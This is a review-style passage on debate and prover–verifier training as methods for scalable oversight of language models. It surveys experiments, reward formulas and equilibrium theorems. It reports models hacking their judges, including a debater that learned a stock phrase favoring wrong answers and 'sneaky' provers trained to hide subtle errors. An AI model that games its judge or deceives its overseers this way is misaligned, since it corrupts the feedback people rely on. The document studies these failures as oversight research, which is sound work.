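On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for tasks without hidden text. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Debate helped the two informative judges little or not at all. Where there was a hidden text, every judge did best by reading it directly.

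Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In half of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity. They suggested that the models had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and that fine-tuning them as judges might help.

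### Letting the model choose its answer

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, had argued that even an untrustworthy model can safely choose which side to argue, provided its developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested an untrained version of this and added open debate, in which one debater defends the model's preferred answer and the other opposes it. They reused existing sessions, asking the model each question directly and then selecting the sessions in which the consultant or debater had defended the model's answer. The model's direct answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

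In open consultancy, judges accepted the model's wrong answers at about the same rate as its right ones. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also some more of the right ones, and overall accuracy was no better. Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate with weaker judges.

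An accurate judge can still provide a useless reward. If the model is right 84% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it will be 84% accurate, but the model will learn nothing because right and wrong answers get the same reward. With open debate, accuracy was somewhat lower but the reward distinguished better between right and wrong answers, much as in the earlier hypothetical critic example.

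In a public discussion of the results, Roger was not surprised that open consultancy failed to catch mistakes. Roger said its purpose is to extract what a model believes, and it can't reveal errors the model doesn't know about. Kenton and colleagues replied that the judge's verdict mattered to them because it is the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Roger agreed that their figures were closer to that feedback than the consultant's own accuracy would be, but said they still didn't capture what happens during training. Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trained a consultant to be convincing, let it choose its side, and checked whether it learned to defend answers it thought were wrong because they were easier to argue for. The exchange also led Kenton and colleagues to look for bugs and correct some of their results.

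### A smaller gain from stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, though the gain was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study. On tasks without a hidden text, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Every debater had an advantage when arguing for the right answer, but on tasks without a hidden text this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Each side made only an opening argument, so the comparison gives little evidence about skill at refuting an opponent.

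A small replication on school mathematics problems, published online, gave similar results. The researchers generated wrong answers with supporting solutions for 100 problems, then ran one-turn debates with seven debaters and four judges. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. Judges were no more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Some judges also seemed to favor debaters from their own model family, which would make the ratings a poorer measure of skill.

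These results support only a narrow version of the claim that "stronger debaters help weaker judges." A debater counts as stronger if it wins more often before a model judge. In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, a debater's underlying model predicted its win rate better than best-of-N or refinement did, so the trend largely compares more and less capable models. The judge was weaker mainly because it had not read the text, and in their headline results it was the same model as the best debaters. It also chose between two answers, one of which was always right, a condition that training does not guarantee. Within those limits, the claim held well for questions about stories and more weakly for other texts hidden from the judge. On problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters and needed to reason better, neither Kenton and colleagues nor the replication found a clear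 link between debater strength and judge accuracy.

### Is a hidden text a fair test?

Khan and colleagues had chosen hidden texts partly because other set-ups had failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, debate beat simpler prompting methods only on questions about common misconceptions. When Claude 2 judged debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4, it did no better on tasks such as general academic knowledge than when it answered alone. They pointed out that a judge can ignore the debate if it already has some idea of the answer, and hiding the text forces it to rely on the debaters.

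In the online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that the abstract overstated the result by not saying that it applied to only one dataset, where the debaters knew more than the judge. The researchers agreed to add caveats. The same reader thought debate probably failed elsewhere because the models were not yet clever enough. That may be right, but the 2024 experiments give little evidence for it, because accuracy on tasks without hidden texts did not clearly improve with better debaters.

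Arnesen and colleagues also doubted that unequal access to a text is a good substitute for unequal reasoning ability. A program can check that a quotation is genuine without understanding the story, but it can't check a difficult step in an argument this way. Kenton and colleagues had a similar worry about relying on a quotation checker. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without a checker, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They expected debates in other fields to need their own checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

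Arnesen and colleagues cited more favorable preliminary work, in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged GPT-4-level debaters on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Together with the modest gain for GPT-3.5 in the DeepMind experiments, this suggests that debate can sometimes help even when no text is hidden from the judge. But it only weakly supports the much larger claim that a judge can follow reasoning it could not have produced.

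### Does best-of-N predict what training would do?

The online discussion also covered what "more persuasive" meant. One reader had expected the researchers to train the debaters against the judge's weaknesses, and thought results from best-of-N would generalise much less. One reply called best-of-N a really good approximation of reinforcement learning. Another said it was a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of training, but that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider range of skill.

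The cautious version seems right, since best-of-N experiments can look reassuring simply because they are too weak to find what would fool the judge. Suppose a model uses a misleading trick in one of every 10,000 arguments. The trick has about a 0.16% chance of appearing among 16 samples, so best-of-16 would almost never select it. In reinforcement learning, each success makes the trick more likely, and over many thousands of debates it could become the model's usual approach.

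Even within this limited range, the results were mixed. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off after best-of-16, though this may be partly because they also made its sampling more random at best-of-32. When a different model from the judge selected the arguments, judge accuracy was lower and increased less clearly with debater skill. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 raised a debater's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy, which they called a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. However, their test put less pressure on the judge than selecting arguments with the judge itself would have, because they asked Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' own model, which argument was most persuasive.

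## The first language models trained to win debates, 2023 and 2024

Best-of-N can only pick among arguments that a model already writes, so researchers had to change the model's weights to see what it learns from winning debates. Two groups did this in 2023 and 2024. One at Anthropic trained its debaters and judge together, while one at New York University trained debaters against a fixed judge. Both groups used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read and told each debater which of two answers to defend.

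### Training the debaters and the judge together

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described experiments with Claude 2. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, debaters had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. So each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, though it could try to anticipate objections. A program verified the debaters' quotations, as in the later study by Khan and colleagues.

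The checker treated a copying error as severely as an invented quotation. In one published example, the question is whether a character called Dan flew a companion to a time-machine factory or to a prison. The answer is the prison. The honest debater quoted the passage that reveals this, in which Dan looks for the place "where they do time", but the checker marked the quotation as unverified.

The team trained the debaters with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The same model wrote both arguments on each question and learned from both. An argument's reward was the judge's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) for its answer minus the logit for the other answer. If the judge gave an answer a 75% chance, the argument for it received about +1.1 and the opposing argument about −1.1. At 99%, the rewards were about +4.6 and −4.6. At first, the team also added a reward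 from a general preference model, but found that it made little difference.

In the initial experiments, the team trained only the debaters, which soon found a phrase that swayed the judge. A debater defending a wrong answer would begin by saying that the right answer might seem correct at first glance, but that a closer look favored its own. This was a small, early case of judge hacking. It stopped being a problem when the team trained the judge alongside the debaters, using supervised learning on the correct answers, presumably because the judge could then learn that debaters used the phrase mainly for wrong answers.

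The team trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500 others. For comparison, it trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without the arguments.

| Training step | Accuracy of the judge that read the arguments | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The debaters also improved, by about 100 Elo points according to Bowman, which would let a trained debater beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. Applying best-of-N sampling to the trained debaters raised their ratings further.

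### Did the judge become more accurate?

Later papers disagree about this result. Arnesen and colleagues wrote that earlier work on training debaters had "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy", citing Radhakrishnan's post. Kirchner and colleagues cited the same post as showing that training makes debaters more convincing and judges more accurate.

The two papers describe different comparisons. Each row of the table above averages over all the debaters, weak and strong, and only the judge changes between rows. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% therefore measures what the judge gained from supervised training on correct answers. Radhakrishnan also tested whether better debaters made the same judge more accurate, by plotting each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, and found no strong effect. Kirchner and colleagues are therefore right that the judges improved,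 and Arnesen and colleagues are right that nobody had shown an improvement from training the debaters, although they worded their claim more broadly.

The judge's gain looks real but modest, at 23 of the 500 test questions, and the post gives no error bars. The blind judge is a useful control because it learned from the same answer key and got no better on new questions, so the other judge must have learned something about how to read arguments.

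The missing trend matters more for debate as a training signal. In a talk about these runs, Bowman was encouraged that the whole system got better at finding true answers even as the dishonest debater became more effective, though he conceded that the absolute scores were "still not great". That improvement belongs to the debaters and the judge together, and the judge was learning from an answer key, so it can't show that rewarding debaters for winning helps. Radhakrishnan thought the missing trend probably reflected the limits of current models and did not count it heavily against debate. In the same data, judge accuracy also depended heavily on how evenly the debaters were matched, which is a warning sign. The trained judge handled unequal debaters better, but Radhakrishnan saw plenty of room for improvement.

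A judge that must be trained on questions with known answers is useful on other questions only if its skill carries over. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to see whether the frozen judge's answers become reliable. According to the post, the test would first require many more tasks. Bowman listed transfer between subjects as a next step.

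### A judge with usable probabilities

Arnesen and colleagues isolated the effect that Radhakrishnan had failed to find. They trained the judge first, on other people's debates, and never updated it on their own debaters' arguments, so any later rise in its accuracy had to come from the debaters.

They first used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They wanted to reward a debater according to the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, but GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities were badly overconfident and bunched near 0 and 1, so a good speech and a slightly better one would get nearly the same reward. GPT-4-Turbo also agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. That would have made consultancy too weak a baseline, as in the study by Khan and colleagues.

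To fix both faults, they fine-tuned the model on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies, using the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels as labels. This judge therefore learned to imitate careful people, whereas Radhakrishnan's had learned from the correct answers. Human verdicts are noisier labels, and roughly one in ten of these was wrong, but people can supply them for questions that have no answer key. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies. Although the judge had learned to write out a percentage, the researchers used the probability it gave to each debater's name as the next word, because those figures were better calibrated.

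The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that another company had adapted to read long texts. Unlike the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, they had read the story, but they were otherwise much less capable. The experiment therefore reproduces only one part of the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve.

Before fine-tuning, Llama was a poor debater. In one published debate it began "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge" and never quoted the story. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,574 speeches, 564 written by people and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions and responses to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a consultant the same way on consultancy transcripts.

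### From verdicts to pairs of speeches

Each debate had two turns. The debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then read both openings and wrote second speeches. The judge read all four speeches and gave a probability for each answer.

DPO needs pairs of outputs written in response to the same prompt, but the judge gives a verdict only at the end of a debate. Arnesen and colleagues therefore used a method they call branching rollouts to score individual speeches. One debater, the target, wrote two openings, and each started its own version of the debate, with the opponent's opening unchanged. The target then wrote two second speeches in each version, which made four complete debates for the judge to score. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the target's answer, and an opening's score was the average over its two debates.

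Suppose the first opening led to debates that ended with confidences of 0.85 and 0.55, and the second to debates that ended at 0.55 and 0.45. The openings then score 0.7 and 0.5, the averages of those confidences. The four debates yield three pairs for training. One pair is the two openings, and the other two are the pairs of second speeches that followed each opening.

In ordinary DPO, the better speech in a pair simply counts as the winner. A speech that scores 0.51 beats one that scores 0.50 as decisively as 0.9 beats 0.1. To keep the size of the difference, Arnesen and colleagues converted each pair of scores into a target preference:

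P = σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the two speeches, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and γ sets how much a difference in scores counts. The debate runs used γ = 7. For the two openings, 7 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, which is the target preference for the first opening. The target is 0.89 for the second speeches that scored 0.85 and 0.55, and 0.67 for those that scored 0.55 and 0.45.

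Training then moves the model's own preference towards the target. DPO reads that preference from how far the probability of each speech has shifted relative to a reference copy of the model:

P_θ = σ(β(Δ₀ − Δ₁))

Δ₀ is the logarithm of the ratio between the first speech's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, and Δ₁ is the same for the second speech. The constant β, which Arnesen and colleagues set at 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from the reference. To match a target of 0.80, 0.5 × (Δ₀ − Δ₁) must equal 1.4, so Δ₀ − Δ₁ must be 2.8. Since e^2.8 is about 16, the model should become about 16 times more inclined to write the first opening instead of the second than it was before. If the scores had been 0.51 and 0.50, the factor would have been only about 1.15. Ordinary DPO sets no such limit and keeps pushing the two speeches apart, however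 close their scores were. (The full loss also included a small term that directly raised the probability of the better speech.)

The researchers tried other ways of scoring speeches, including the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its log-odds, which Radhakrishnan had used. After one round of training, the models trained on these two scores beat one trained with ordinary DPO but lost to the model trained on plain confidence, winning 41% and 42% of debates against it. In this comparison, the researchers chose the reward that produced the most persuasive debater, without considering which reward led to the most accurate verdicts.

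The researchers ran the whole procedure twice. In the first round, the fine-tuned model debated itself on 1,252 questions. Each side took a turn as the target, so every question gave six pairs, for a total of 7,512. In the second round, the newly trained model debated itself and produced 7,512 more. They then pooled all the pairs and trained again, starting from the same fine-tuned model.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater with iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than online reinforcement learning, because DPO was easier to implement and tune. In each round, the model learned from a fixed batch of speeches and received no verdicts on new ones. The speeches were refreshed only once, so a trick that fooled the judge could spread only if it appeared in one of the two batches. The results therefore show how fairly mild optimisation pressure affects a judge. Online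 training of multi-turn debaters followed in 2026.

### Better debaters, slightly better verdicts

The researchers tested checkpoints from the second round on 433 new questions. The model won 31% of its debates against the other checkpoints before DPO and 67% after. The final model beat the version it had started from in 82.5% of their head-to-head debates.

Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points between the first and last of these debaters (p < 10⁻⁶). This was the first evidence that training a model to win debates could make a fixed judge more accurate, and the training used no answer key. The gain is small, equivalent to about 17 of the 433 questions. The p-value is presumably so low because the judge gave many verdicts on each question across several checkpoints. It makes chance an unlikely explanation for the trend on these questions, but it isn't evidence that the trend holds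 for other kinds of task.

Consultants also became more persuasive after DPO, with the judge siding with them about half the time, up from 36%. The starting figure may have been low because the only consultants in the judge's training data were people and GPT-4-Turbo, so the judge probably rated Llama's arguments as weak. The judge's accuracy showed no trend as the consultants improved.

### What each baseline isolates

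In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge sees both sides, can compare them directly, and reads speeches by debaters who trained against an opponent and can respond to one. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues added two versions of consultancy that used the ordinary consultants, without further training, and changed only how the judge read their speeches.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge scores the two separately, and the researchers average the results. If a judge believes the consultant for answer A with probability 0.8 and the consultant for answer B with probability 0.7, then in single consultancy it accepts whichever answer it hears argued and is right in one of the two cases. In the ensemble, the probability of A is 0.8 from the first score and 0.3 (1 − 0.7) from the second. These average to 0.55, so the judge picks A, the answer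 with the stronger case. Averaging cancels out the judge's general tendency to agree, so the difference between single and ensembled consultancy measures the value of having evidence for both answers.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives a single verdict. Unlike the ensemble, this lets the judge weigh the cases side by side. Debate differs from double consultancy only in that the debaters trained against an opponent and can read the opponent's opening before they write their second speech.

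The researchers also asked the debater, before DPO, which answer it would rather defend. It chose the right one 66% of the time, which gave them a rough way to divide the questions into easy and hard. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all checkpoints, was as follows:

| Format | All questions | Questions on which the debater chose the right answer | Questions on which it chose the wrong answer |
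|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, but seven of those points don't depend on having an opponent. Four come from hearing both sides, and three come from comparing them in one transcript. Earlier studies that compared debate only with single consultancy may therefore have credited debate with benefits that any two-sided presentation would bring.

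The remaining two points are more interesting for training than their size suggests. Arnesen and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-turn debates and consultancies, training separate models for each. With one turn, neither side can reply to the other, so the judge sees the same format in debate and in double consultancy. Only the training reward differs, because a debater learned from verdicts on both sides together and a consultant from verdicts on its own speech alone. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant.

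This is probably the study's best evidence that competing against an opponent changes what a model learns. The comparison uses the same judge and the same format, and it makes refutation a very unlikely cause.

### More quotations, and a second judge

After DPO, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultants quoted 70% less, though the amount varied so much that the change was barely significant. They also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

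The presence of an opponent may explain the difference. A judge may accept an unsupported assertion when reading it alone, but it looks weak beside a rival speech full of verified quotations. Debaters that give too little evidence lose, so training discourages this. A consultant has no opponent, so it can learn to say whatever its particular judge tends to accept.

To check for that kind of overfitting, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a second judge, a GPT-4o model they had not fine-tuned. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. So most of what the debaters had learned also persuaded GPT-4o, while much of what the consultants had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

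The transfer result is evidence against the cruder forms of judge hacking, but it can't rule out weaknesses that the two judges share. Both are OpenAI models of about the same generation, and a tactic that fools every language model would also produce a correlation close to 1.

Adding quotations doesn't always improve an argument either. In one published debate between copies of the fully trained model, the question is what a man meant to ask his girlfriend. One debater ends its second speech by quoting several sentences about the man kicking a broken elevator door. The quotation is genuine but has almost no bearing on the question. A judge favoring verified quotations could reward such padding, though the overall rise in accuracy suggests that enough of the added quotations were useful.

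### Little sign of refutation

Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation influenced the judge, although the 2018 proposal relied on debaters to expose each other's errors. Accuracy rose only from 75% to 77% when debaters could read and answer each other, and that gain may have come from the difference in training. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which debaters could not reply, as after two-turn debates.

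Either the debaters weren't refuting each other properly or the judge wasn't using their refutations. The published transcript about the girlfriend suggests that the debaters were at fault. One of them claims that its opponent's key quotation is not in the story, then gives what it calls the actual wording, which is the same sentence. It had made a similar complaint in its opening speech, before it had seen anything from its opponent. These speeches are phrased as rebuttals but don't refute the opponent's argument, which is perhaps unsurprising for an eight-billion-parameter model that learned to debate from a few thousand examples.

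Arnesen and colleagues offered a different explanation for why debate beat consultancy. Hearing both sides gives the judge more chances to see a decisive piece of evidence, reading them together lets the judge compare their strength, and training against an opponent discourages models from using tricks. On this account, debate is a contest in presenting evidence, so it works only if the correct side has better evidence and the judge can recognise it as better.

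That account fits the numbers well, but it makes the result less reassuring for tasks with no text to quote. In a debate over whether a long proof is sound, the honest side may have nothing to show except the error in the other side's reasoning. If the judge can't follow that criticism, comparing the two cases won't help. Kenton and colleagues had found in 2024 that debate helped much less on tasks without a hidden text, as we would expect if this account is right.

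Together with other studies, Arnesen's results cast doubt on long exchanges of rebuttals more than on criticism itself. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges gained nothing from extra rounds, and suspected that the debater with the wrong answer grew more persuasive as the debate went on. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which a critic responds to a solution and found that the critic's first message accounted for all of the improvement over consultancy. Where the critic helped, verdicts based on that message alone agreed with verdicts on the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. That message is already a refutation because the critic has read the solution it attacks, whereas Arnesen's debaters wrote their openings without seeing their opponent's.

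Replies may also matter more when the judge is weak. In reinforcement learning runs in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to hack, and that letting the proposer answer its critic could make up for the judge's weakness. GPT-4-Turbo was judging a much smaller model, so replies probably mattered less.

### Models that never chose an answer

Both groups assigned each debater its side, so neither trained a model to give better answers. On every training question, the model learned to argue for the false answer as well as the true one. The judge's accuracy can rise even if the model has become much better at lying, as long as it has improved even more at defending the truth.

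The results on easy and hard questions allow a rough estimate of what would happen if the model defended the answer it preferred. In debate, the judge agreed with that answer 82.5% of the time when it was right and 34.3% when it was wrong. The judge would therefore accept a right answer 48 percentage points more often than a wrong one, compared with 44 points in double consultancy and about 39 in the ensemble. Differences of that size would make a strong training signal. However, the model had not been trained to answer questions or rewarded for choosing well. Such a reward might have taught it to choose the answers that are easiest to defend.

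Arnesen and colleagues noted that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments that confuse the judge. In a talk on the study, Michael, one of its three researchers, said that models were still not very good at debating or judging. He expected that debate would need as much investment and human feedback as RLHF already receives before it could compete. He also said that researchers had barely explored how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that the model still moves towards the truth. This problem can arise when a model writes its own answers. It does not arise when one of the two answers is always right, because picking the better-supported side then pushes the model towards the truth.

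## How prover–verifier training works

In Anthropic's 2023 debate runs, the debaters found a stock phrase that swayed the judge. The phrase stopped working once the team trained the judge on the correct answers alongside the debaters. Prover–verifier games are built around this kind of judge training. The prover learns to write convincing solutions, some correct and some deliberately wrong, and the verifier learns from them to tell the two apart.

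### From interactive proofs to a game between networks

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from complexity theory. In 1985, two groups of researchers independently described proofs that take the form of a conversation. The prover has unlimited computing power but may lie, while the verifier is honest but can do only quick computations. Such a conversation counts as a proof system if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with some small probability.

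In a standard example, the prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures, so that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network the result came from. If the structures differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

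People designed that test, but Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether neural networks could discover such tests by playing a game with each other. In the game, the verifier must answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no. The prover sends a single message and the verifier can't ask questions, so the game resembles a written proof more than a conversation.

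### Why the verifier should commit first

The main result of the 2021 paper concerns the order in which the players choose their strategies. A strategy here is a set of network weights, which determines how a player behaves on every problem. If one player (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) then chooses its best reply, game theorists call the stable outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader anticipates the follower's reply and picks the strategy that does best against it.

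If the prover commits to a strategy first, the game fails because the prover does best by revealing nothing. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time, and the prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends an empty message, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is only 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

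If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can adopt a rule that accepts only valid proofs. The prover can then get a "yes" only by sending a valid proof, so it gains nothing by being vague. Anil and colleagues proved that, with this order, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The verifier must commit before it sees the problem, since otherwise it could pick the strategy that always gives that problem's answer.

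When both players choose their strategies simultaneously, every complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so are some useless outcomes. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send good ones, and if the messages are worthless, the verifier has no reason to read them.

Anil and colleagues tested the game on tiny tasks. In one, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one small plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but could examine only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the patch that looked most like it. The verifier looked there and decided for itself.

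The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training without checking the claims, by learning to recognise some incidental feature of the prover's messages that went with true claims. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and either kept training the prover against it or directly optimised the messages to win acceptance. The verifier from the game resisted nearly all of these attacks, while one trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. For the plus-sign task, these results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

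Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the theorem depends on assuming that some available verifier never makes a mistake. Once they allowed the verifier a small chance of error, as interactive proofs normally do, an equilibrium could be an invalid protocol and a valid protocol might not be an equilibrium. In their counterexample, one true case is so common that the verifier lowers its average loss by accepting too readily, which lets false claims through. This happens because the loss is an average, while soundness must hold in the worst case. They showed that scoring both players on their worst cases makes equilibria and valid protocols match again, though this is much harder to do in training.

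### A definition of checkable solutions

Anil and colleagues' verifier answers a question about the input. The verifier that Kirchner and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2024 reads a worked solution to a math problem and estimates whether the solution is correct. They call a prover's solutions checkable if the solutions meet versions of the same two conditions. Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

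- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier fully accepts every solution. Soundness means that no prover from the same model family can get the verifier to give a wrong solution any credit. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to one family because they want to know whether a verifier can reliably check solutions from a particular kind of system, rather than from every conceivable one.

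Under this definition, a solution's correctness depends only on its final answer. A verifier can therefore accept a solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out without violating soundness. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could also meet both conditions by comparing final answers and ignoring the reasoning. The definition corresponds to something like readability only when the verifier is too weak to do this.

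Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes correctness with checkability, since a model may get some problems wrong and still write easily checked solutions to the rest. Their version requires the verifier to accept the prover's solutions that have correct answers, and sets no such requirement for the others. This seems closer to what people mean by checkable, and it lets them train one model to find answers and another to explain them.

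### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers the prover's helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions, and its sneaky role, in which it should write incorrect ones. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) used similar roles earlier. Its cooperative "Merlin" and adversarial "Morgana" both try to influence a single verifier, "Arthur", which can also output "don't know".

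In the 2024 game, the verifier's loss is its average error in scoring helpful and sneaky solutions, weighted equally. The prover must always earn more for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must earn more for those the verifier scores higher. The theorem is that the verifier, helpful prover and sneaky prover are in an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first if and only if completeness and soundness hold.

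The simple direction is that if both conditions hold, no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already writes correct solutions that get the top score. The sneaky prover gets a score of zero for every wrong solution, but a correct one would earn even less because it doesn't suit the role. The verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve either.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier has zero loss. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by giving a correct solution. If the verifier gave a correct helpful solution less than full marks, its loss would be above zero. If any wrong solution could earn a score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. Each case contradicts the starting assumption, so both conditions must hold. The order of play matters because the verifier must choose a rule that withstands the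 best attack the sneaky prover can find afterwards.

This second step requires the verifier to have zero loss, which is guaranteed only if training can produce a perfect verifier. Kirchner and colleagues leave this assumption implicit, while Kim and Lee state it in the proof of their version. The theorem therefore shows that the game has the right target, but not that a small model can reach it.

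Other assumptions of the proof also fail for real models. The proof allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, so a helpful prover can always switch to a correct solution, but a language model samples its solutions at random and can't solve every problem. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best attack, and no theorem guarantees that alternately training large networks will reach an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore aim to meet the two conditions only approximately. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions and few of the wrong solutions that limited adversarial training can find.

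Soundness is especially hard to test because it covers every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports two tests on graduate-level science questions. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. In the second, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, and Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs. As the paper acknowledges, these rates describe only two strategies and give no upper bound on how often a prover that adapts to the verifier could succeed.

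### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used a set of grade-school mathematics problems and added 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half, so that the two models never trained on the same question. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had received light training on written mathematics. In the main runs, the prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

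Each round begins with a fresh copy of the small verifier. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and balance them so that half of each prover's solutions are correct. Otherwise, the verifier could do well just by learning which prover tends to be right.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem x, one correct (z₁) and one incorrect (z₂). It gives each solution a score V, which can be any number, and its loss is −log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 higher. A small extra term in the loss keeps the scores centred near zero.

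The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover by PPO. The prover is a single model whose prompt randomly assigns it one of the two roles. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to write an otherwise coherent explanation with a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point the flaw out. In the main runs, the round ends when the incorrect sneaky solutions score as highly as the correct helpful ones.

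The verifier's training data for the next round then also includes the new solutions. Both models return to their starting weights, so only the collection of solutions carries over. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), an exploit that worked in one round no longer convinces the next verifier, so the prover must look for another. In a published example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round finds Shawna's age correctly but then writes 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round works out Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then multiplies correctly to reach the wrong answer, 75.

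Freezing the verifier while the prover looks for a reply imitates the order of moves in the theorem, but only partly. A true leader would choose its rule by anticipating the next attack, whereas this verifier learns only from earlier ones. It can become robust to new attacks only if what it learns from old ones generalises.

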